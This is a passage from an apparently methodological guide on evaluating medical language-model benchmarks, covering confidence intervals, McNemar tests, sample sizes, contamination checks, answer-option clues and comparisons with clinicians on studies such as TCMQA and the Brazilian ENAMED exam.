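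Cases can also be grouped in less obvious ways than by a shared history. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) uses 60 real cases from 12 physicians. Each physician has habits in naming syndromes and choosing herbs, so a model that matches a physician on one case is more likely to match that physician on the next. If each physician supplied five cases and ρ were a modest 0.1, the 60 cases would give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of ±12 points.

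### Comparing two models on the same questions

People often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. This wastes information when both models have answered the same questions. Harder questions lower both scores, so taking the difference between the models on each question removes much of the variation that comes from which questions were chosen.

Suppose two models answer the same 300 questions:

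| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 225 | 30 |
| Model A wrong | 15 | 30 |

Model A scores 85% and model B 80%. Only the 45 questions on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If b is the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

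Here the standard error is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points. If the tester had only the two percentages and treated them as scores on separate sets of questions, the interval would run from −1.1 to 11.1 and include zero.

McNemar's test measures how easily a lead like this could arise by chance. If the models were equally good, each of the 45 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would then be 0.036, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. For larger numbers, checking whether (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84, the threshold for 5% significance, gives nearly the same answer. This test also assumes that the questions are independent. If they share cases, a clustered standard error calculated from the differences is appropriate instead.

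The Japanese exam study shows why the choice of statistical test matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 771 of the 793 questions correctly (97.2%) and Grok-4 758 (95.6%). Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of their four models. The 13-question difference may well be luck, but they used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two models' answers as if they came from different questions.

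McNemar's test might have given a different result. Gemini missed 22 questions and Grok missed 35. If they had no misses in common, the questions that only one model missed would split 35 to 22, which is not significant. If they had ten in common, the split would be 25 to 12, which is significant (p = 0.047). At least ten shared misses is quite possible, since some questions are hard for every model. The study's supplementary files contain all the answers, so anyone could check.

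One model may be better than the other even if the difference in their scores is not significant. Even if the questions are treated as separate, the interval for Gemini's lead runs from −0.2 to 3.5 points. The data are compatible with no difference and also with Grok making more than twice as many mistakes as Gemini.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Before writing questions, a tester should decide how small a difference the test needs to detect. The power of a test is the probability that it finds a difference of that size when there is one, and 80% is a common target. The number of questions needed is approximately:

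n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the models, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. V is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two models if they answer separate sets of questions, or d − δ² if they answer the same questions, where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right.

If two models score 80% and 85% on separate sets of questions, V is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875, and telling the scores apart takes about 900 questions per model. If both models answer the same questions, and exactly one model is right on 15% of them, V is 0.1475 and about 460 questions are enough. The table shows the number needed for other differences in score, with the same 15% assumption for shared questions.

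| Accuracies to tell apart | Separate sets, questions per model | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 110 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 460 |
| 80% and 83% | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 2,900 |

The saving depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. If two models with accuracies of 80% and 85% made unrelated errors, exactly one of them would be right on 29% of questions, and testing both on the same questions would save nothing. The tester can estimate d by running two existing models on a small pilot set.

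Miller concludes from a similar calculation, with a target difference of three points, that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Few teams can write and check that many questions on a narrow medical subject. A test with 60 questions can still detect large differences, such as between scores of 60% and 90%, but it cannot rank several good models.

### Subject scores and many comparisons

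Even on a large test, the score for a single subject can be uncertain because some subjects have few questions. Of the 4,801 TCMQA questions that practitioners also answered, Huang and colleagues count 1,982 that at least one practitioner labelled as internal medicine, but only 84 on the ear, nose, throat and eye. At 80% accuracy, the margin is ±1.8 points for internal medicine and ±8.6 for ear, nose, throat and eye. TCM-3CEval, another test described earlier, has only 30 to 40 questions in many of its subjects, so one answer changes the score for such a subject by about three points.

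One remedy is to combine a model's score on a subject with a prediction based on its results on other subjects, as Fogliato, Patil and colleagues do in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024). The prediction gets more weight when the subject has fewer questions. Suppose a model scores 70% on the 84 questions, with a standard error of five points, and the prediction from its other results is 82%. If true subject scores also typically differ from such predictions by five points, the two figures get equal weight, and the estimate is 76%. Fogliato and colleagues found that this kind of estimate was more precise on average than either figure alone. It could still hide a real weakness in one subject, so a clinic worried about insulin doses should write more questions about insulin.

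Dividing a test into subjects also multiplies the number of comparisons. If two models are equally good in 20 subjects, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one subject will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). TCMQA's 29 models form 406 pairs, so about 20 pairs would appear to differ even if all the models were equally good.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* (Stelling, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on questions from a German admission test for medical schools, which measures reasoning more than medical knowledge. Of the 28 pairs, seven had a McNemar probability below 0.05, but only one was below the corrected threshold of 0.0018. In the Japanese study, Gemini's lead over Grok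 on questions with images had a probability of 0.04. Correcting for just the six pairs of models on that type of question would lower the threshold to about 0.008, so the lead would no longer be significant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their many comparisons raise the risk of false findings.

The Bonferroni correction is strict, so real differences often fail it. It helps to choose one main comparison before running the test and treat the others as suggestions to check on new questions. Picking the best of many models also tends to select an inflated score. If ten models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make unrelated errors, the best of them will score about 88% on average on a 60-question test. A clinic that chooses the top scorer should expect it to do worse on the next set of questions.

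### Variation between runs

When a model's answers vary from run to run, its total score often changes less than the individual answers do. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 answered 335 questions five times and got between 201 and 208 right, but it changed its response to between 21% and 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next. Newer models are often more consistent, but even when a model's total is stable, a patient who asks the same question twice may get different answers.

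A model's total score can also vary widely between runs. Stelling and colleagues tested seven of their eight models on all 144 questions five times, using the models' public websites. Qwen3-Max's scores stayed within two points of each other, whereas Gemini 2.5's best and worst runs were 20 points apart. A single run could have placed Gemini near the top of the ranking or at the bottom.

Random sampling of each answer probably cannot explain so much variation. If answers varied independently, the standard deviation between runs on 144 questions could be at most 4.2 points (√(0.25/144)), but it was 8.4 for Gemini and 8.8 for Grok 4. These figures are rough because they come from five runs, but they are about twice the limit. Something seems to have changed many answers at once, perhaps an update by the provider or earlier questions in the same session.

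Larger tests usually give steadier scores. *Jais 3* (2026) reports results from running each of its Arabic-focused models three times on every benchmark. The average standard deviation between runs was 3.1 points on a test with 100 questions, but 0.2 points or less on several large ones.

Averaging several runs reduces this variation but not the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Repeats also don't add questions to the sample, so a tester who asks 60 questions five times each should average the five scores for each question and then calculate the standard error from the 60 averages.

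Published intervals do not always include both kinds of variation. Stelling and colleagues give Qwen3-Max's accuracy as 68.2%, with an interval from 66.9% to 69.4%. They calculated the interval from the five run totals, so it describes how much the average would vary if the model answered the same 144 questions again. For a different set of questions of the same kind, the margin could be as large as 7.6 points. The Japanese study asked each question only once, so its intervals cannot separate the two sources of variation.

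### Errors that more questions do not remove

A confidence interval accounts only for random error, not for bias caused by wrong reference answers, leaked questions or an unrepresentative choice of topics. Such bias pushes every score in the same direction, however many questions there are.

Adding questions to a test narrows the margin of error around a score but does not correct the bias from wrong reference answers. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%, but 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the model never matches them. Its expected score is 76%. The margin is ±10.8 points with 60 questions, so the interval will usually include 80%, but it shrinks to ±1.9 points with 2,000 questions, and the interval will usually exclude 80%.

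With 300 checked, sound questions, the score typically differs from the model's true accuracy by 2.3 points, all from chance. With 5,000 unchecked questions, 5% of which are faulty, chance adds only 0.6 points of error, but the faulty questions bias the score by four, so the typical error is about four points. The smaller test is therefore better for estimating a model's accuracy, though the larger one may be better for ranking two models, because faulty questions can leave their order unchanged.

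## Checking for leaked questions and for answers reached from the wrong cues

A model can choose the right option without knowing the relevant medicine. It may have seen the question during training, or the wording or the options may give the answer away. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

The effect of leaked questions on a score is easy to estimate. Suppose a model would answer a share *a* of the questions correctly without help, and remembers the answers to a share *c* of them, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Then:

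score = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

Suppose two models have each memorized 30% of a test's answers from leaked questions. The one with a true accuracy of 60% would score 72%, and the one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 93%. Leaked questions therefore raise weak models' scores the most. The strong model gains three points, but that can still change its rank because the leading models' scores are so close.

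Most of the medical benchmarks in the MedCheck audit included no measures to deal with contamination. There are several ways to check for it, but most are better at finding a leak than at ruling one out.

### Searching the training data and hiding part of a question

The most direct check is to search the training data for each test question. The search has to match long runs of identical words, because short ones such as "what is the most likely diagnosis" appear in thousands of unrelated texts. A match shows that the question was in the data, but not that the answer was next to it or that the model memorized it. The tester should therefore compare the model's accuracy on matched and unmatched questions. Finding no match is less conclusive, because the search would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a forum post in which a student retells the question from memory.

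Outsiders can rarely run this search, because most developers of leading models keep their training data secret. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, argue that any public clinical benchmark has probably been part of some model's training, since so few medical datasets are public. That is a sensible assumption for MedQA, but it doesn't show how many points a particular model gained.

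A tester without access to the training data can check for leaked questions by hiding part of a question and asking the model to fill it in. For example, the tester could hide the last option in the invented question about Graves' disease, which was Addison's disease. Little in the case points to that disease in particular. A model that supplies the exact missing wrong option on many such questions has almost certainly seen the test. Hiding the correct option would be less informative, because a good model can work it out.

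A model that fails this check may still have been trained on the questions. It can learn which answer goes with a question without being able to write out the other options, and its developer may have trained it not to reproduce long passages.

### Comparing old exams with new ones

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. Many exam boards set a new paper every year, so a tester can compare a model's scores on papers from before and after that date. A lower score on the new paper may mean that older questions leaked into the training data, but the new paper may also be harder or follow newer guidelines. Human candidates' average marks in each year help to separate these explanations.

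The comparison also needs more questions than one exam usually provides. If a model scores 95% on 500 old questions and 90% on 100 new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues used Japanese exams from 2019 and 2025, which would suit this check, but their overall accuracy figures combine the two years.

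Comparing several models makes the result easier to interpret. On TCM-Eval, for example, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B had nearly the same overall score, but Kimi-K2 scored about 14 points lower on the newly written questions than overall, while Qwen3-235B scored less than three points lower. If the new questions were just harder, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts. Kimi-K2 probably had some advantage on the old questions, although this could come from training on either similar exams or the test questions themselves.

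LingLanMedBench shows how hard it is to judge contamination from scores on different kinds of question. Its licensing questions, from exams between 2000 and 2016, are probably the only part that is on the web with answers, and models also score highest on them. These questions may simply be easier, since they cover what every new practitioner should know, while the others include obscure facts about particular products. GPT-OSS-120B did worse on them than on the single-answer fundamentals, but that could be because the model was trained on little Chinese exam material in general. Testing the same models on licensing exams from after their training would give much better evidence.

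### Fresh questions from Brazil

The 2026 edition of ENAMED, Brazil's national exam for medical education, was probably new to the models tested on it. Da Silva, Roeder and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, gave its 99 valid questions to ten systems five times each, in Portuguese. They shuffled the questions and answer options for every run and turned off web browsing.

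Charcot, a Brazilian medical system, scored 97.0%, GPT-5 94.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9% and GPT-4o 90.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored lowest of the ten, at 73.7%. The paper gives no exam date and includes no contamination check, so we can only infer from the exam's year that the models had not seen the questions. That inference is strong for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but weaker for Charcot, whose developer does not disclose its training data or whether it looks things up in a database. GPT-4o's result suggests that a model can score about 90% on a medical exam without having seen the questions, although it had probably seen older exams with similar ones.

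Item 77, about health beliefs in Indigenous communities, is useful for detecting leaks because its preliminary reference answer was wrong. The preliminary key gave D, but all ten systems chose B in every run, and the exam authority later changed the key to B. A model that had memorised the preliminary key would have chosen D, so this result can rule out that kind of leak. It can't rule out training on the corrected key, which would also have led a model to choose B.

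Da Silva and colleagues suggest using such agreement between models to find errors in answer keys. At least three systems consistently chose the same "wrong" option on nine questions, and the paper reports a correction to only one of these questions. On item 97, about a short child, seven of the ten systems chose the same answer, which differed from the key. GPT-5 and Gemini consistently diagnosed delayed growth, while the key was familial short stature. Agreement between models is therefore a reason for a doctor to reread the question, but the models may well share a mistake.

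### Rewording questions and keeping some private

If a model has memorised a question's exact wording, changing the wording should lower its score. The tester can replace "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack", change the patient's age where it doesn't matter, and put the sentences in a different order. But rewording can also make a question clumsy or introduce a mistake. A fair check therefore makes the same kinds of change to questions that have never been public, as in this invented example:

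| Questions | Original wording | Reworded | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public since 2020 | 94% | 86% | 8 points |
| Never published | 88% | 84% | 4 points |

The rewording itself probably accounts for about four points of the fall on the public questions. The other four suggest that the model had memorized the original text, if the test is large enough to rule out chance. Even without the extra fall, the model might have benefited from a leak, because a model that has learned an answer from a test question can often give it when the question is reworded.

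Keeping questions private is the best protection against leaks, but it prevents anyone outside the team from looking for wrong reference answers. Sending the questions to a commercial model also gives its provider a copy, so the tester should check whether the provider may train on them. One compromise is to replace part of the private set each year and publish the retired questions so that others can check their quality.

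Testers can also generate new questions whenever the old ones may have leaked. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvalArena, a benchmark that testers can regenerate, and uses it to compare six leading models in a round robin. Regeneration limits leaks, but experts must review each new set because generated questions can have wrong answers. For the diabetes clinic, it is probably enough to keep 100 of its 300 questions private and compare the chatbot's accuracy on those and the other 200 each time the provider updates the model.

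### Clues in the options and the prompt

Scores can be too high even without a leak. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models on about 38,000 questions from Polish exams. They report little evidence that the questions had leaked, but the best model's score fell by about 30 points when they changed the form of the questions.

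The answer options can contain clues. Lasik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues in which models that saw only the options beat the baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 33 percentage points. If three options are antibiotics and one is a diuretic, a model may guess that the question is about infection and rule out the diuretic. Testers can check for such clues by deleting the question stems, and should rewrite the questions that several models still get right.

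A test about a fictional organ almost entirely prevents models from answering by recalling medical knowledge. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented a gland called the Glianorex and generated textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it. In the first version of the study, *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the textbook. The models averaged 67% on that version, according to *Can AI Fake Medical Knowledge?* (2024), a summary by the software company PromptLayer.

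Models could not have known facts about the Glianorex in 2024, so their correct answers must have come from something else. Some may reflect legitimate reasoning. If a question describes a patient whose gland produces too little of a hormone, replacing the hormone is a sensible treatment even for an imaginary gland. Others may come from patterns in how a model wrote the questions, such as making the correct option longer or more precise than the others. Doctors' scores on the same questions help separate the two, since doctors can also reason about glands but may not notice these patterns. A high score on generated questions doesn't show that real exam questions contain equally strong clues. Because the test is now public, newer models may have been trained on text about the Glianorex.

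The tester can also put a clue in the prompt by accident. Lasik and colleagues found that models favoured whichever letter the prompt gave as an example of the answer format. If the prompt says "reply with a single letter, for example C", an unsure model may answer C more often. The researchers removed the example and, where they could, restricted the model's output to the permitted letters.

### Shuffling the options

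Wen and colleagues tested eight models on questions from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. They took questions that the models had answered correctly, altered them in three ways and measured how often the answers stayed correct. Each answer was the majority vote of five attempts.

The first change was to shuffle the options and, in one version, to add more. Most large models still gave the right answers, but small ones often did not. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had memorised answers and repeated them regardless of the new order.

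Guessing can produce the same pattern without any memorisation. Suppose a model can reliably answer 40% of a test's four-option questions and picks C on the rest. It will get another 15% right by luck, for a total of 55%. If the tester keeps only the questions the model got right and shuffles their options, the model will still get the original 40% right, but only about a quarter of the lucky 15%. Its accuracy on the selected questions falls from 100% to about 80%, even though the test was not in its training data. Wen and colleagues chose questions that several models had answered correctly, which leaves fewer lucky answers, so guessing may explain only part of the fall they found. They could measure that part by running the same check on questions that have never been public.

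The second change was to ask which statements were true or false rather than which option was best. When all the options were shown, most large models stayed consistent in recognising true statements. When the other options were hidden, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ, two models that reason before answering, became substantially less consistent. Small models did better here than on the shuffled questions, which suggests they had some of the knowledge but did not always use it.

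### Replacing the correct option

The third change removed the correct answer. Even when "none of the above" was listed as an option, all the models chose wrong options substantially more often than before. When it was mentioned only in the prompt's instructions, most models were right less than 40% of the time.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did a similar experiment on MedQA, which gives exact figures. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions, and a clinician checked whether it was now the right choice. The 68 questions that passed formed the test. All six models did worse:

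| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

The scores of the other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, fell by between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table don't match on which model's score fell by how much. The printed confidence intervals seem to come from a different set of questions, since their limits are all multiples of 1/74. The larger drops are too big for these problems to matter much. DeepSeek-R1 answered only six fewer questions correctly, a drop that is significant under the exact version of McNemar's test only if no question changed from wrong to right.

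The two versions of each question set different tasks. To answer the original, a model only has to choose the best of four options. To choose "none of the other answers", it must be confident enough to reject the other three. If a model can reject each wrong option 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). Its score could therefore fall by about 20 points even if it relied on no memorised patterns, which weakens Bedi and colleagues' argument that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same.

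Some altered questions may also have no clear answer. Many exam questions ask for the "best next step", and when the best option is removed, the second best may still be reasonable. This may be why 32 of the 100 questions were left out of the test. Only one clinician checked them, and others might have rejected more.

A useful control is to replace a wrong option with "none of the other answers" and keep the correct one. A model that avoids the phrase out of habit will do well on this version and badly on the one where the phrase replaces the correct answer. A model that is unsure of the medicine will sometimes choose the phrase when it is wrong. Human candidates should answer both versions too, since they may also have learned to distrust this option. Whatever causes the drop in score, it should matter to a clinic, because a doctor who gives a chatbot three possible diagnoses needs to know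 when none of them fits.

### Harder formats for the same questions

Lasik and colleagues changed 26,077 of their questions, about two-thirds of the collection, in four ways. In one group, where questions listed several statements and offered combinations of them as options, models had to give the full set of true statements. In a second group, the researchers removed options such as "C and D are correct", so models had to select every correct answer. In a third, they replaced the right option with "none of the answers is correct", and in a fourth, they removed all the options. Qwen3.5-122B, the best model in this harder setup, scored 28.4 points lower on the English exams and 31 points lower on the Polish ones than on the original questions.

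The scoring rule probably explains part of this fall. A model earned credit for its list of true statements only if the whole list was right. If a model judges each of four statements correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole list right only 66% of the time. The original format offered only a few combinations, so a model could use the options to correct a mistake about one statement.

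Some questions make little sense when they are asked as open questions, without their options. Six medical experts judged a sample of the models' open answers, and in 167 of 1,200 judgements they rejected the question itself as unclear or invalid. These faulty questions would have lowered the models' scores on open questions. Lasik and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the open answers, and its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.65. It accepted 270 of the 743 answers in the final comparison, while the experts accepted 220, so its leniency would have raised the models' scores.

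The harder format is still worth using. Patients do not give a chatbot five options, so the lower score may well be closer to how the model would perform in a clinic. But the 30-point fall combines the effects of removing the clues, making the task harder and scoring more strictly, so it is not an estimate of how much of the original score was undeserved.

### Removing and swapping images

Questions with images allow a stricter check. If a question depends on a photograph, a model that never receives the photograph should do no better than chance. In a 2025 preprint, researchers used this idea in a series of stress tests on models that read both text and images, with 1,141 questions from *JAMA* and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The last column of the table covers a different test, in which they replaced the image with one that made another option correct.

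| Model | JAMA, image removed | NEJM, image removed | NEJM, image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 83.3 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.8 → 47.5 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 76.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 71.7 → 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

Clinicians who rated the collections found that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone. A good model should still get those right, so the small drops in JAMA scores are not a sign of cheating.

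The results were more informative on NEJM questions that the researchers had selected because they require the image. Without it, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 34% and 38%, whereas random guessing among five options would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually refused to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing.

In several published examples, the whole question was "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five diseases, so the models had only the list to work from. Changing the order of the diseases lowered their scores by six points at most. Replacing all four wrong options with other plausible diseases lowered the four models' scores to between 17% and 20%, so the original list must have helped them. They may have remembered these public questions from training or learned which diseases make good quiz answers. Testing them on unpublished image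 questions would help show which explanation is right.

The results with swapped images are harder to interpret. The four newer models lost 24 to 34 points, which the researchers take as evidence that the models rely on learned links between an image and an answer. If so, the models should keep giving the original diagnosis. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did this in one example, still answering dermatomyositis when the new image showed porphyria. But in another, all five models responded to an image of a cerebral aneurysm with Paget disease, which was neither the original diagnosis nor the new one. Memory of the original answer can't explain that error. The replacement images came from a web search, and although someone checked each one against its label, some may have been less typical than the journal's images. Counting how often the models kept the original answer would distinguish reliance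 on learned links from trouble with less typical images better than the fall in accuracy does.

The researchers also combined five of the tests into a robustness score, which is hard to use. One part lowers the score if a model does worse without images, and another lowers it if the model does better than chance without them. A model that uses images properly therefore loses points on the first part for doing what the second rewards. By the published formula, GPT-4o scores about 0.95 and GPT-5 about 0.83, even though GPT-5 was far more accurate with the images. Testers should report each change separately.

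The researchers read the models' explanations by hand to judge the reasoning, and found correct answers with false justifications, including descriptions of features that were not in the image. Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini, which improved by a few points.

A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a model used the image. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, reviewers judged 70.2% of the models' image descriptions plausible for the diagnosis the model had given, whether or not the image showed those findings. The models diagnosed 10.6% of cases correctly from the image alone and 24.0% when the prompt also described the patient. In the second setting, they often based their diagnosis on the patient's symptoms and said little about the image. Radiologists also use a patient's history, so this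 is a fault only when the model ignores an image that contradicts the history.

The diabetes clinic can run the same kind of check on text. It could write pairs of questions that differ in one fact that should change the advice, such as normal kidney function in one version and severe impairment in the other. It could add pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name. Two doctors should answer every version first, so that the clinic can discard pairs on which they disagree. The chatbot earns a point only when it gets both versions right. If it recommends metformin in both versions of the kidney question, it has probably responded to the word "diabetes" without taking kidney function into account.

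## Comparing a model's score with clinicians' scores

If practising doctors score 65% on questions where a model scores 87%, they may have been in a hurry, working outside their specialty or answering a slightly different question. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the model knows more medicine.

### What a fair comparison needs

The model and the clinicians should answer the same items with the same instructions. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 51 Kenyan medical graduates on 507 cases that nurses had written. The researchers told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines where appropriate. They told the clinicians to advise a nurse, and the clinicians wrote their answers by hand. The median answer was 100 words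 long for the clinicians and between 377 and 1,015 for the models. On a five-point scale for not omitting critical information, the clinicians averaged 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68. The clinicians may well have left out things that any nurse would know, and Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks were not equivalent.

How much time and help to allow depends on the claim being tested. If the test compares what a model and a doctor know, neither should be able to look anything up, but if it compares the advice a patient would get, both need the resources they would normally have. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support*, a breast cancer study, set a strict limit of 30 minutes for 50 questions, or 36 seconds each, and banned consultation. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025) came closer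 to ordinary working conditions by letting their three radiation oncologists search the literature and the internet, but not use generative AI.

Clinicians also need a reason to try hard, because volunteers in a study do not have a career at stake as exam candidates do. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend running a pilot study to check that the task is clear and the pay is fair, and including a few easy questions to detect people who are not paying attention.

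A model should be compared with clinicians who do the kind of work being tested. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) compares the system with "real doctors" in its headline, but the study compared it with generalist physicians in a controlled simulation, and specialists might have done better.

A comparison also needs enough clinicians. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced hospital physicians on 79 real emergency cases. At triage, o1 gave the right or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, and the physicians did so in 54.4% and 48.1%. Adding cases would make these three figures more precise but would show little about how other doctors would perform. If doctors' true accuracies have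 a standard deviation of ten percentage points, variation between doctors alone gives the average of two doctors a standard error of about seven points (10/√2), compared with 1.3 points for 60 doctors.

Readers can judge these conditions only if the testers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks testers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and resources, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's.

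### Graders who cannot tell the source

Hiding the names on the answers often fails to blind the graders. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" from ChatGPT 3.5's answers, but their three graders still recognised 98.6–100% of them. In the radiation oncology study, graders correctly identified 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the experts'.

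Newer models' writing can be harder to recognise. In *Confidence without consensus*, eight urologists correctly identified only 49.3% of the research abstracts written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. But abstracts follow a fixed form, so this result may not apply to medical advice.

Testers should check blinding by asking graders to guess the source of every answer. Brodeur and colleagues did this, and both graders chose "can't tell" about 84% of the time. When they did guess, the first grader was right about nine times in ten, while the second was wrong most of the time. Blinding therefore seems to have worked for most answers, though a few probably had recognisable features.

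Giving human and model answers the same word limit and layout also helps. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) gave all answers a similar layout, length and style before five physicians rated them. Overall satisfaction, which is a poor substitute for accuracy, was about the same for human and model answers, and the human answers scored slightly higher on reliability and clarity. The human writers were researchers who had searched the literature, so the format may not be the only reason they did so much better than the Kenyan clinicians.

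### TCMQA: 101 practitioners and 4,801 questions

For TCMQA, the large collection of TCM exam questions, Huang and colleagues recruited 101 licensed practitioners and gave each 150 questions. Three practitioners independently answered each of 4,801 questions. Individual answers were right 62.1% of the time, and at least two of the three practitioners were right on 64.9% of the questions. Nine of the 29 models scored higher than this majority vote, and Qwen2-7B scored highest, at 86.7%.

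The models were about as likely to answer a question correctly whether the practitioners got it right or wrong. Qwen2-7B scored 87.3% on the 616 questions that all three practitioners missed and 86.5% on the 1,696 that all three answered correctly. If its correct answers were unrelated to the practitioners', both would be right on 56.3% of the questions (0.867 × 0.649), and they were both right on 56.5%. For all 29 models, kappa (agreement beyond chance) with the practitioners' majority was between −0.02 and 0.02.

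Qwen's lead over practitioners is probably due in part to differences in what they know. Practitioners scored 50.9% on regulations, which they may rarely need to recall word for word, while the best model scored 87.9%. On diagnosis and basic theory, the model led by only about 15 points. But differences in knowledge do not easily explain a complete lack of agreement on which questions are hard, because badly worded or complicated questions should be harder for both.

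Qwen2-7B did equally well on questions that practitioners found easy and hard. This could be because it had memorised answers, since many of the questions come from past papers on the web. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy was just as unrelated to the practitioners', but it cannot have memorised most of the answers, because it scored only 40.9% on these questions.

Wrong or outdated reference answers would make good practitioners lose marks on the same questions. But Qwen2-7B missed only 78 of the 616 questions, so at most 78 reference answers can be wrong, unless the model gave the same wrong answers, which it might have learned in training. Experts with reference books could check the reference answers to 100 of the questions. Huang and colleagues had already excluded questions that practitioners flagged as faulty.

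The practitioners seem to have hurried. They spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each question, including the time to label its subject and rate its difficulty. They spent only slightly longer on the questions they rated hardest (23.6 seconds) than on those they rated easiest (20.3 seconds), although they got only 40.4% of the hardest ones right. The paper does not report what the practitioners were paid or whether they could consult books.

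Huang and colleagues argue that practitioners agreed about which questions were hard, because all three missed a question far more often than chance would predict. But the same three people answered all 150 questions in a block, so differences between groups of practitioners could produce the same pattern. Suppose that every question is equally hard, that half of the groups consist of people who are right 85% of the time, and that the other half consist of people who are right 40% of the time:

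| Practitioners who were right | Actual questions | Expected if all are equally able | Expected with strong and weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 616 | 254 | 527 |
| One | 1,067 | 1,267 | 1,175 |
| Two | 1,422 | 2,110 | 1,472 |
| All three | 1,696 | 1,171 | 1,628 |

The last column is close to the actual results. In this example, whether the majority is right depends on who answered, not on the question, so it would be unrelated to whether a model is right. Weaker practitioners might also rate more questions as hard, which would explain why the ratings predicted practitioners' accuracy much better than models' accuracy.

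The real groups may not have differed this much, and anyone can check by calculating each group's accuracy from the public responses. The lack of agreement is probably due to some groups answering hurriedly, while memorised answers may have raised Qwen's score. Until someone checks, 64.9% is better treated as the score of practitioners answering quickly than as the level of knowledge that TCM practice requires.

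### Sixty TCM physicians and 16 models

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* used 60 real outpatient cases instead of exam questions. Sixty physicians from 47 hospitals, with an average of 13.5 years in practice, each diagnosed six cases, so every case had six physicians' reports. Sixteen models diagnosed all 60. Physicians and models received the same records and used the same report format, which covered everything from the diagnosis to the herbs, doses and advice. Five senior experts in traditional Chinese medicine scored each report on nine dimensions, each on a five-point scale, without being told who had written it.

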